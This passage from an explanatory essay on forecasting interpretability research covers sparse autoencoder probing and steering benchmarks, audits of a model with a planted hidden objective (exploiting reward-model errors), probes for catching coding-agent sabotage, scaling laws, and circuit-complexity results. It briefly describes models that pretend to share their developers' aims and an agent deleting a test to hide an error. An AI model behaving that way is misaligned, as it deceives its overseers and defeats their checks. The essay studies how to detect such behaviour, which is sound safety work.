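Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what such experiments measure. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data, because the test depends on a separate assumption that classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, answered that he would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's. He thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, or that "harmful intent" isn't a single concept inside the model.

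Nanda's second possibility, which matters for a forecast, is that the model may have its own concept that overlaps almost completely with what people call harmful intent but differs in unusual cases. An SAE that found this concept would be working correctly but would still perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. A commenter in the same discussion suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. The ground truth would then come from the model rather than a human definition.

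### Steering and the effect of better labels

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change what it writes, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. Steering tests whether a feature influences the model, which detection alone cannot show.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, using 500 concepts and two Gemma models. They took the concepts from the labels of existing SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. To test detection, they had another language model write texts with and without the concept, including deliberately confusing ones that used a related word in a different sense. To test steering, they gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions while pushing them towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer separate grades of 0, 1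 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

The overall grade is the harmonic mean of the three grades. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall grade zero. This prevents a method from getting a high grade by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
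|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. The researcher averages the model's activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. This method beat SAEs at both tasks. For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than either method.

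Most of the SAE's weakness in detection came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues used training examples rather than labels to choose the feature, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so some of the texts were probably easy to tell apart without knowing anything about the model. Choosing a better feature did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst at steering, so a forecaster can't use evidence about detection to settle a question about steering, or the reverse.

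A forecast also has to allow for changes in the baseline. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the model with two billion weights and 1.07 on the one with nine billion, while SAE steering stayed at about 0.17 on both. Larger models follow instructions better, so a technique that competes with instructions has to improve just to keep its place. (How SAEs themselves change with size is a matter for the next section.)

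Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' low scores were at least partly due to poor labels. Language models had written the labels, which often described individual words and missed broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested how much label quality mattered, and they claim in the subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their own posts, instead of asking a language model for labels. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in much of the text of posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in other posts. They scored each match on these two criteria, discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each of 11 websites. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features,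 choosing the steering strength separately for each one, and graded the answers with AxBench's method.

For several of the websites, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (an average of about 0.59 on this model). Prompting still did better. The SAEs came from the same public collection that Wu and colleagues had used, so most of the gain came from better labels and settings. A forecaster who had treated 0.17 as those SAEs' limit would have been badly wrong sixteen months later.

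The comparison has weaknesses. LoRA's score came from the original 500 concepts, whereas the SAEs were tested on "baseball" and other tags that had survived several rounds of selection. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. *Steering LLMs?* partly addresses this. The gap between SAEs and prompting almost closed on the grade for including the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. The researchers had also kept four websites and one of the two model layers out of the tuning process, which is good practice. But each set of 50 features came from an SAE with about 131,000, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not how many.

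Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products. They consider it useful mainly for checking that a feature's label is right. If steering with the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label, which correlation with a set of posts could not provide.

These studies aren't fully independent. All of them used Gemma models and Google DeepMind's SAEs for those models, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model. Nanda was an author of both negative studies of probing. Three negative results are stronger evidence than one, but a forecaster shouldn't weigh them as if they came from unconnected groups testing unrelated SAEs.

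### Discovering concepts that nobody named

Every test so far began with a concept the researchers already had in mind. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs are the wrong tool for detecting known concepts. Someone who can already define harmful intent can train a probe on examples of it or ask a language model to identify it. An SAE can offer a list of candidate concepts to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

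One of their examples starts with news headlines and the number of readers each attracted. An SAE turns the headlines into features, which might represent protests or questions that begin with "how to", and the researcher looks for features that predict readership. Researchers have used the same approach to look for concepts that predict the party of a speaker in the US Congress. In another example, researchers examine which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers or after it writes the first line of a poem. In all of these cases, researchers are trying to find the concepts instead of starting with ones they have already chosen.

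Peng and colleagues say that this distinction cleanly separates the negative results on SAEs from the positive ones. It fits the studies they discuss, but they drew it after seeing the results, so those studies can't be used to test it. The positive results are also less well tested. Researchers can check a discovery about headlines against a ground truth by testing whether the concept predicts readership for headlines the SAE didn't see. For a concept inside a language model, the closest equivalent is to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

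Techniques used for discovery also need to be compared with baselines. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, and a feature that responded to full stops did surprisingly well. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, which is the kind of unexpected finding Peng and colleagues have in mind. But when the researchers ran a logistic regression classifier on millions of tokens of other text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion from the classifier.

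The SAE was still more convenient, because a public website already had labels and examples for its features. The lead researchers also suspect that their simpler method would miss an accidental pattern only the second or third most important in a dataset. Researchers could test discovery fairly by planting several such patterns in each of many datasets and counting how many a team finds in two days with and without an SAE. The counts would measure how much the SAE helps, and a forecaster could extrapolate from them.

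Marks sees a different use for interpretability, between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Sometimes people know what they want to find but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it expects the questioner to believe, and in most training data these are the same. Without examples in which they differ, nobody can train an ordinary probe to tell them apart, but a researcher who could read the model's features might still be able to. Marks attributes perhaps 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to cases like this one.

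Marks and his colleagues had tried the idea on a classifier that relied on gender when it shouldn't have. They removed features related to gender without using any data that separated gender from what the classifier was meant to predict. Other researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought and became less confident that the method would work on a harder one, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since anyone willing to invest heavily in interpretability could collect the missing examples instead.

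### Audits and circuits in larger models

Audits test techniques on a task closer to Amodei's goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the details of the blue-team audit he describes. The planted flaw was a tendency to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use during training. Three of the four blue teams found it, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Unlike the others, the team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data and could only send it prompts and read the answers.

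The result is weak evidence about the value of looking inside the model, even though the researchers could check the teams' answers against the ground truth. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, the team without access would have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, and the data may have mattered more. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, had proved a good baseline in this audit. He took this mainly as a sign that interpretability beats other methods less often than he had thought.

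An experiment to separate the two advantages would need some teams with only the weights, some with only the training data, some with both and some with neither. It would also need many models with different problems, since all four teams investigated the same model. Until someone runs a reasonably large comparison of this kind, estimates of the chance that access to internals helps an auditor will rest largely on judgment, and a forecast about the "planted problems" question from the previous section should have a wide range.

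*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a rare published figure for how often circuit tracing works. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They noted that the detailed examples in the paper were successes. In one, the model seemed to choose the rhyming word "rabbit" before writing the line of verse that would end with it. When the researchers suppressed the feature for that word, the model ended the line with a different one.

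That intervention checks the explanation of one poem. The 25% figure instead reflects the researchers' own judgment of which explanations were satisfying, with no independently known circuit to compare them with. The prompts also weren't a random sample of what people ask a chatbot. A forecaster can reasonably start from 25% when estimating whether experts will find a graph useful. That figure is probably too high for estimating whether the graph is correct and complete, since an explanation can satisfy its readers and still leave out part of the mechanism.

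Activation verbalizers need their own baseline, a language model that reads only the coding agent's visible output. If a verbalizer describes an activation as "deleting a test to hide an error" and the output already shows the agent deleting the test, the baseline model might write the same sentence. The useful measure is how often the verbalizer is right about something the baseline model can't infer, such as a secret that the auditor trained the agent not to reveal. Calculating that rate requires counting the wrong descriptions and those that merely repeat the text, as well as the impressive ones.

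### Whether understanding has made models safer

Barez and colleagues organize their survey around the question "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They say interpretability could help developers evaluate, predict and control what models do. But they consider it unclear whether present mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They treat interpretability as one of many methods, to be combined with behavioural tests, and warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could give false confidence.

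The measurements seem to justify this caution. The best result for safety is that a linear probe, which takes little compute, recognized harmful requests almost perfectly in a test with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues expect such probes to be practical for monitoring frontier models today. But preventing harm also depends on what the developer does after an alarm and how users adapt. None of the experiments above measured whether looking inside a model reduced the number of people harmed, so a forecast about Casper's fifth tier has no measured baseline.

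## Extrapolating from small models to large ones

The company with the coding agent can test a probe on the agents it has now, but it wants to know about the most capable agent it will have in December 2027. The usual way to extrapolate is to measure the technique on models of several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law when it relates a measured quantity to model size, data or compute. Developers already use scaling laws to plan large training runs, predicting how far a language model's errors will fall with more compute, so it is natural to try the same with interpretability.

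### Fitting the curve

The usual formula is

E(C) = E_min + a·C^(−b)

C is the scale, here the amount of compute used to train the model, and E(C) is the technique's error at that scale. E_min is the floor, the error that would remain however large C became. The rest of the error, a·C^(−b), shrinks as C grows. Its size when C is 1 is a, and b sets how fast it shrinks. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies this reducible part by 10^(−b), so it halves when b is 0.3. For a measure on which higher is better, the formula subtracts the reducible part from a ceiling instead of adding it to a floor.

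Suppose the company tries its probe on three agents trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and the probe misses 50%, 35% and 26% of planted sabotage. The miss rate falls by 0.15 from 1 to 10 units and by 0.09 from 10 to 100, which is 0.6 times as much. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible error by 0.6, then b = −log₁₀ 0.6 ≈ 0.222. The drop from 1 to 10 units equals a − 0.6a = 0.15, so a = 0.375 and the floor is 0.50 − 0.375 = 0.125.

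This curve passes exactly through all three points, but the formula has three numbers to adjust and could do the same for any three errors that fall by less each time. The exact fit is therefore no evidence that a floor exists. A curve without one, 0.495·C^(−0.142), has only two numbers to adjust and still comes within about 0.007 of every measurement:

| Compute | Measured error | Curve with a floor | Curve without a floor |
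|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.260 | 0.257 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.174 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 0.142 | 0.070 |

If the company measured each error on 1,000 acts of sabotage, chance would typically shift the results by about 0.015, so the data fit both curves. But the company wanted a probe that catches 90% of sabotage, and the probe reaches that rate at about 80,000 units of compute on the curve without a floor but never reaches it on the curve with one.

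Testing more cases at the same three sizes is a slow way to find out which curve is right. The company would need about 19,000 acts of sabotage at the middle size to make the gap between the curves twice the typical error. Testing 1,000 cases at 10,000 units would be far more informative, because the curves are 0.04 apart there and the typical error would be about 0.012. When a forecaster can either test a wider range of sizes or measure a narrow range more precisely, the wider range is usually the better choice.

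### Circuits and explanations in bigger models

Some of the early evidence comes from a single large model, which shows whether a technique can be applied at that size but not how its results change with scale. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The researchers studied how the model, when answering multiple-choice questions, gets from knowing the right answer's text to naming its letter. They measured how strongly each component pushed towards each possible output, traced which earlier tokens the components drew on, and overwrote activations with values from other prompts.

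These existing methods worked on Chinchilla and narrowed the behaviour down to a small set of components. Some seemed to represent something like "the Nth item in a list". But when the researchers replaced the usual answer letters with random ones, this explanation accounted for only part of what the components did. A forecaster can conclude that size alone did not stop the tools from running in 2023, but the evidence on whether their explanations stayed correct was mixed.

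To compare explanations across model sizes, researchers need a score that means the same thing at every size, and such a score is hard to design. In 2023, Bills and colleagues proposed an automatic score for explanations written by a language model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this score gives too much weight to whether an explanation covers the cases where a feature is active, and too little to whether it also covers cases where the feature is inactive. For example, one feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well.

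The problem gets worse as SAEs grow, because their features become more specific and a broad explanation is wrong more often. If the score changed with SAE size, a forecaster could not tell how much of the change came from the explanations rather than from this flaw.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Gao and his coauthors at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to SAEs on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same design. They trained their largest SAE, which had a dictionary of 16 million entries, on 40 billion tokens. They measured reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than that guess.

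Including a floor made their curves fit substantially better, although they had not initially been sure that there should be one. Their formula for GPT-4 depends on n, the length of the list, and on how many entries may be active at once. With 32 active entries, it works out to roughly

E(n) = 0.20 + 1.49·n^(−0.163)

At 16 million entries, this gives an error of about 0.30, including a floor of 0.20. Taken literally, the floor means that an SAE of this kind with 32 active entries would leave a fifth of the variation unexplained no matter how many entries were in its list. Allowing more active entries lowers the floor but makes each activation harder to interpret.

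Nobody can tell from the curve what the floor consists of. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which would be harmless to miss, or kinds of structure that an SAE cannot represent, which might be important. The second possibility is a concern because the SAEs that Smith and colleagues tested seemed to discard useful information.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives more hopeful results. It reports on SAEs trained on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, in this case from astrophysics and machine learning. It found "precise power-law scalings", and its formulas have no floor. In those formulas, the error falls with the length of the embedding at exponents between 0.12 and 0.18, close to the 0.163 above. Embeddings differ from GPT-4's activations, so both results may be right. But as with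 the sabotage probe, a curve without a floor can fit well over a short range even if a floor exists, and extending it far enough would predict a nearly perfect SAE.

Reconstruction error is also only a proxy for what researchers want from an SAE. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with an infinitely long list could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own entry, but would explain nothing. A more meaningful test is to run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and measure how much worse its predictions become.

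The researchers did this with GPT-4 and their largest SAE. By one common measure, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. A score of zero on this measure is the performance of the model when all activations at that layer are set to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The researchers preferred to measure the compute needed to train an ordinary model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE in place. This was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A forecast based only on the 98.2% figure would therefore underestimate how much work remains.

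Larger SAEs describe a given language model better, but larger language models are harder for SAEs to describe. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of active entries the same, SAEs needed longer lists to reach the same error on larger models, and lengthening the list reduced the error less. A forecast of how well SAEs will describe the leading model of 2028 therefore has to account for growth in both SAEs and models, and the answer depends on whether spending on SAEs keeps up with spending on models.

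### Models built to be interpretable

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by training a model that is easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using the weight-sparse training introduced earlier. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers trained the models to write Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark.

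The researchers measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit behind each task. To find each circuit, a program searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task to a fixed standard with every other component frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

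The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging the number of opening brackets over the text so far. If this explanation was correct, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to misjudge the depth. Very long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than the fact that it looks sensible.

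The effect of scale depended on what the researchers scaled. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller, as one would hope. Training it on more text also improved its predictions, but generally made its circuits larger. A plot of circuit size against total compute would therefore mix two opposite effects.

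The hopeful trend may also not last. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because the chips used to train language models handle scattered zeros inefficiently. They expect some improvement but think such models will probably never reach the frontier. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, or to train a sparse model as a stand-in for an ordinary one on a single important topic, such as deception.

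A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models seemed to have their own explanation, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This supports the idea that sparsity makes a small model more readable. The researchers used one of the existing sparse coding models, a pair of models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million weights for comparison, so the result adds little evidence about large models.

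### A prediction tested at 8 billion weights

The most direct test of extrapolation so far comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to small models and compared the predictions with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

Steerling-8B is a version of the concept bottleneck described earlier. Just before the model produces its output, a concept module splits the activation into three parts: a sum of named concepts from a library of 33,732, a sum of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and a remainder. Because the parts add up to the full activation, the model's score for any output token splits exactly into a contribution from each part. To train the named concepts, the company automatically labeled more than a trillion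 tokens of text.

The team measured four things:

- **Concept loss** is the error in detecting which named concepts are present in a passage.
- **Independence loss** is the statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts, which should carry different information.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of the output score that comes from concepts, named or unnamed, and not from the remainder.
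- **Known concept alignment** is a rating from 1 to 5, by a language model, of how well a concept's label matches the tokens it promotes most.

The researchers fitted two kinds of curve to each measure. One uses total compute and has the same form as the formula above. The other, the joint fit, treats the number of weights P and the number of training tokens D separately: e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β)), where e is the floor or ceiling. Here are the predictions for Steerling-8B and the results:

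| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from weights and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that three of the four measures were close to the values predicted from compute and that the fourth, independence loss, was better than predicted. They also say that all four improve with scale, and that models therefore become easier to understand as they become more capable. The result is encouraging, and few interpretability researchers have tested their curves this way, but there are several reasons to trust it less than the table suggests.

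The small models with concept modules differed in compute by a factor of only about 31, but the extrapolation to Steerling-8B covered a further factor of about 250. The small models therefore gave little evidence of where the curves level off. In the fit of independence loss to compute, the 90% interval for the floor ran from 0, which would mean perfect separation, to about 3.7, which is much worse than the actual result. The researchers advise reading several of the fitted floors and ceilings as bounds.

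The joint fit described the small models much better than the fit to compute alone, but did not predict the large one better overall. For independence loss, it explained 94% of the variation among the small models, compared with 75% for the compute-only fit, but the large model's actual loss was about two and a half times what the joint fit predicted. On alignment, the joint fit's error was also roughly twice as large as the compute-only fit's, and on concept contribution it was slightly smaller. A curve with five adjustable numbers can fit patterns in small models that don't hold in large ones.

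The large model also differed from the small ones in more than size. The figures in the table were measured after a second stage of training, called mid-training, in which the team changed the recipe, partly because independence loss had gone wrong. Independence loss was 1.907 at the end of the main training, 1.546 after mid-training and 2.863 after the final stage, in which the model learned to follow instructions. The last figure is worse than either prediction. The other three measures held steady or improved. A question about Steerling-8B's independence loss could therefore have resolved as better or worse than predicted, depending on which version of the model it specified.

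A close prediction is also only as informative as the measure being predicted. Suppose that a typical passage contains 10 of the 33,732 named concepts and that the loss is an average over all 33,732. A detector that ignored the passage and gave every concept the same small probability would already have a loss of about 0.003, so correctly predicting a loss of 0.002 is not very informative. Concept contribution includes unnamed concepts, so it can be high even if most of the output comes from concepts nobody has identified. When the team showed participants the words most typical of 100 concepts sampled from its library, the participants judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in only 55% of responses.

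Near the end of the main training, the team tried to steer the model towards chosen concepts, using the model's own direction for each one. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. The four measures had missed this problem because none of them tested whether a concept responds to steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored better overall, as it had in AxBench. Mid-training included practice at responding to steering, which then improved to about the level that prompting had reached before.

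The team's prediction of the model's language loss depended on whether the curve had a floor. The curve with a floor predicted 2.61, the curve without one predicted 2.25, and the actual loss was 2.72, so including the floor cut the error from 0.47 to 0.11. The curve with a floor turned out to have the right form, although the small models gave little information about where it would flatten. The 90% interval for the floor ran from about 0.14 to 2.47.

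Other forecasters can easily copy the basic design. Before extending a curve to a future model, they can leave out the largest model they already have, predict its result from the rest, and see how far off they are. If the curve misses by 0.05 after a tenfold jump, it is hard to believe a claim that it will be accurate to within 0.02 after a thousandfold jump. Publishing the prediction before the result is known is better still. Madsen and colleagues published their prediction together with the results, and they built the model, so readers have to trust that the outcome did not influence the choice of curve.

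### The price in capability

Concept modules reduce capability far less than weight sparsity does. Because the library has a fixed size, the module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights in the main network but only about 4% of Steerling-8B, and it would be under 1% of a frontier model. Madsen and colleagues compare pairs of small models with and without the module and conclude that it shifts the scaling curve by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow.

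The evidence at full size is weaker. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%, with individual averages from 48% to 67%. Those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, which may explain the difference. But the gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests and five other models averaged about 45%. The models also differ in data and design, and the team did not train a version of Steerling-8B without the concept module, so it is unclear how much of either gap is due to the module.

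The concept layer adds little compute, but its exact split covers only the last step, from concepts to output. The network that activates the concepts is an ordinary large transformer, and its internal steps are about as hard to follow as those of any other. Weight-sparse training makes such steps readable but multiplies the compute by hundreds. A forecaster should therefore be wary of asking whether "interpretable models" will become competitive, because the probability could reasonably be high for models with a concept layer and very low for models that people can read all the way through.

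### Jumps and reading costs

Extrapolating from small models can also miss problems that appear in a larger one. In Steerling-8B, independence loss stayed low for most of the main training, then rose sharply in the final third. Over the same run, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The researchers traced both problems largely to a training schedule that hid more and more of each text from the model. They had tried this schedule on smaller models, where it looked slightly better than the alternative and showed neither problem, so a curve fitted to those runs would not have predicted either one.

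Other jumps come from how people define success. Suppose an explanation of what a coding agent did has 20 links and is useful only if every link is right. If a technique gets each link right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole explanation is right only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 90% per link, this rises to 12%, at 95% to 36% and at 99% to 82%. Someone who tracked only complete explanations would see almost no successes for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if accuracy per link rose gradually throughout. It therefore makes sense to fit the curve to accuracy per link and use it to calculate the success rate for complete explanations.

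Even a technique that keeps improving may come to need too much compute to be practical. In the formula for SAEs on GPT-4, halving the reducible error from its level at 16 million entries takes a list about 71 times longer, or more than a billion entries. Longer lists also need more training data, and the researchers found that the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of entries. If the compute per token grows in proportion to n, the total compute grows as n^1.65. Halving the reducible error would then take more than 1,000 times the compute and leave the irreducible error unchanged.

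The time people need to read circuits may become a limit sooner. Gao and colleagues interpreted three sparse circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The components in the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections, including those the task doesn't use. Those in the circuit for nested lists have 283, and the parts the researchers left out of their main description have another 1,217. An earlier method based on SAE features produces circuits with hundreds of thousands of connections. At nine connections a day, a researcher would need about 44 working years to read a circuit with 100,000.

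Language models could do much of this reading, and Gao and colleagues expect that large circuits may require it. They also raise the possibility that capable models do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case faster reading would not help. The coding-agent question set a limit of 5% of the agent's own compute. A forecaster therefore has to extrapolate compute as well as error, because the question still resolves "no" if a probe reaches 90% but uses twice that much compute.

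## Theoretical limits and how much they rule out

Extrapolating a trend assumes that the results it predicts are possible. Several researchers have argued that some of interpretability's goals are out of reach no matter how many resources go into them. If such an argument is sound, the forecaster should give a probability near zero, whatever the trend suggests. But impossibility arguments often rule out less than they seem to, so the forecaster has to check whether they cover the event in question.

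Route planning shows how this works. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no program can quickly find the shortest route through every possible set of towns, yet delivery companies plan routes for their vans every morning. Three questions explain how both can be true:

- Does the argument concern the worst case or the typical case? The hardest sets of towns may be ones that no company serves.
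- Does it rule out approximate answers as well as exact ones? A route 5% longer than the shortest is good enough for a van.
- Do its assumptions hold for the systems that matter? If the distances between towns could be any numbers at all, no fast program could even guarantee a route within ten times the shortest. On a real map (leaving aside one-way streets), going direct is never longer than going through a third town. This fact alone allows a fast method whose routes are never more than 50% too long.

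In interpretability, the systems that matter are trained networks, a tiny and unusual fraction of all the networks that could exist.

### Finding the smallest circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, plain stacks of neurons that also form part of every standard transformer. In the paper, a set of neurons is a sufficient circuit for an input if, with all the other neurons off, it gives the same output as the whole network. The task is to find a sufficient circuit with at most a given number of neurons, or to report that none exists.

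Trying every set of neurons soon becomes hopeless as networks grow. A network with 30 neurons has about a billion possible sets, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Adolfi and his coauthors proved that the task is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method for solving any NP-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The task is still hard when the network is shallow. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input, rather than just one, is probably harder still. The researchers think this gap partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on a test dataset and then fail on other inputs.

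These are worst-case results. Most of the proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network, so anyone who could answer the question quickly could also solve the original problem quickly. There is no obvious reason that training a model on text would produce networks like the ones used in these proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing circuit-finding programs often disagree with one another or return unfaithful circuits. That evidence seems weaker to me than they suggest, because a program would also fail if the behaviour had no small circuit to find.

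They rule out several kinds of approximation too. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within a percentage of the smallest that the user can set as low as they like. But a fast method that always comes within a factor of ten could still exist, and a researcher might be content with 500 neurons where 50 would do. Another result rules out fast methods that are wrong in only a small number of cases. Those cases are drawn from all possible networks, so a method could fail on a great many and still work on most of the networks people train.

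A slightly different question is easy to answer. Suppose a researcher turns off a network's neurons one by one, and the output is right at the start but wrong once every neuron is off. At some point, turning off one more neuron must make the output wrong. The neurons still on just before that point form a sufficient circuit, and the researcher knows at least one neuron that it can't do without. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs, or about ten if the researcher repeatedly halves the range in which the change must lie. However, the circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and his coauthors call such circuits quasi-minimal. They think that a popular circuit-finding program, which removes one component at a time if doing so barely changes the behaviour, is solving this easier problem.

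Hard problems can also have good heuristics, which are methods that often work but aren't guaranteed to. Because finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into satisfiability, a logic problem that existing solvers handle well in many practical cases. Other heuristics need little computation. The computation needed for the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model, so going from 10 places to 20 multiplies it by about four. Researchers still have to test whether the resulting circuit is right.

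A forecaster should therefore give almost no chance to "By 2030, someone will publish a fast method that finds the smallest sufficient circuit in any network." The theorems have little bearing on "By 2030, a program will find circuits that reproduce at least 95% of a leading model's behaviour on 9 out of 10 randomly chosen tasks," and even less on the company's sabotage probe. Of the tasks Adolfi and his coauthors studied, the closest to the probe is finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, which they proved is easy.

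### Several explanations of one network

Even with unlimited computing power, a researcher might find more than one explanation that fits a network's behavior. Suppose a small network outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It might check whether at least one switch is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for "only the left" and "only the right" and output 1 if it finds either. Both explanations give the right output for all four settings of the switches.

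Two explanations of a network can agree on its outputs but differ about the steps in between. A natural way to test them is to overwrite internal values and see which explanation correctly predicts the new output. In very small networks, researchers have found that this test doesn't always settle the question. Two different algorithms can both get a perfect score, and a single algorithm can match several different sets of directions in the activations equally well. Accepting approximate answers makes circuits easier to find but worsens this problem, because more explanations meet the looser standard. Language models have the same problem in a less exact form. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can arrive at several distinct circuits for one behaviour depending on how they do the analysis.

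A more complete explanation can resolve some disagreements about how a network works. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained to work out the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence, and explained them in terms of matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues later studied the same task and described a different algorithm, based on blocks of related rearrangements. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked and used it to partly unify the two explanations.

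How much this matters for a forecast depends on how the question is worded. There may be no right answer to whether researchers will find "the" algorithm behind a behaviour, but there is one to whether an explanation will predict what the model does on new inputs, even if two explanations pass. Likewise, the company can ignore a dispute between two accounts of how its agent commits sabotage if both flag the same runs, but it should worry if they differ on a kind of run that nobody has tested.

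### Predicting a system without running it

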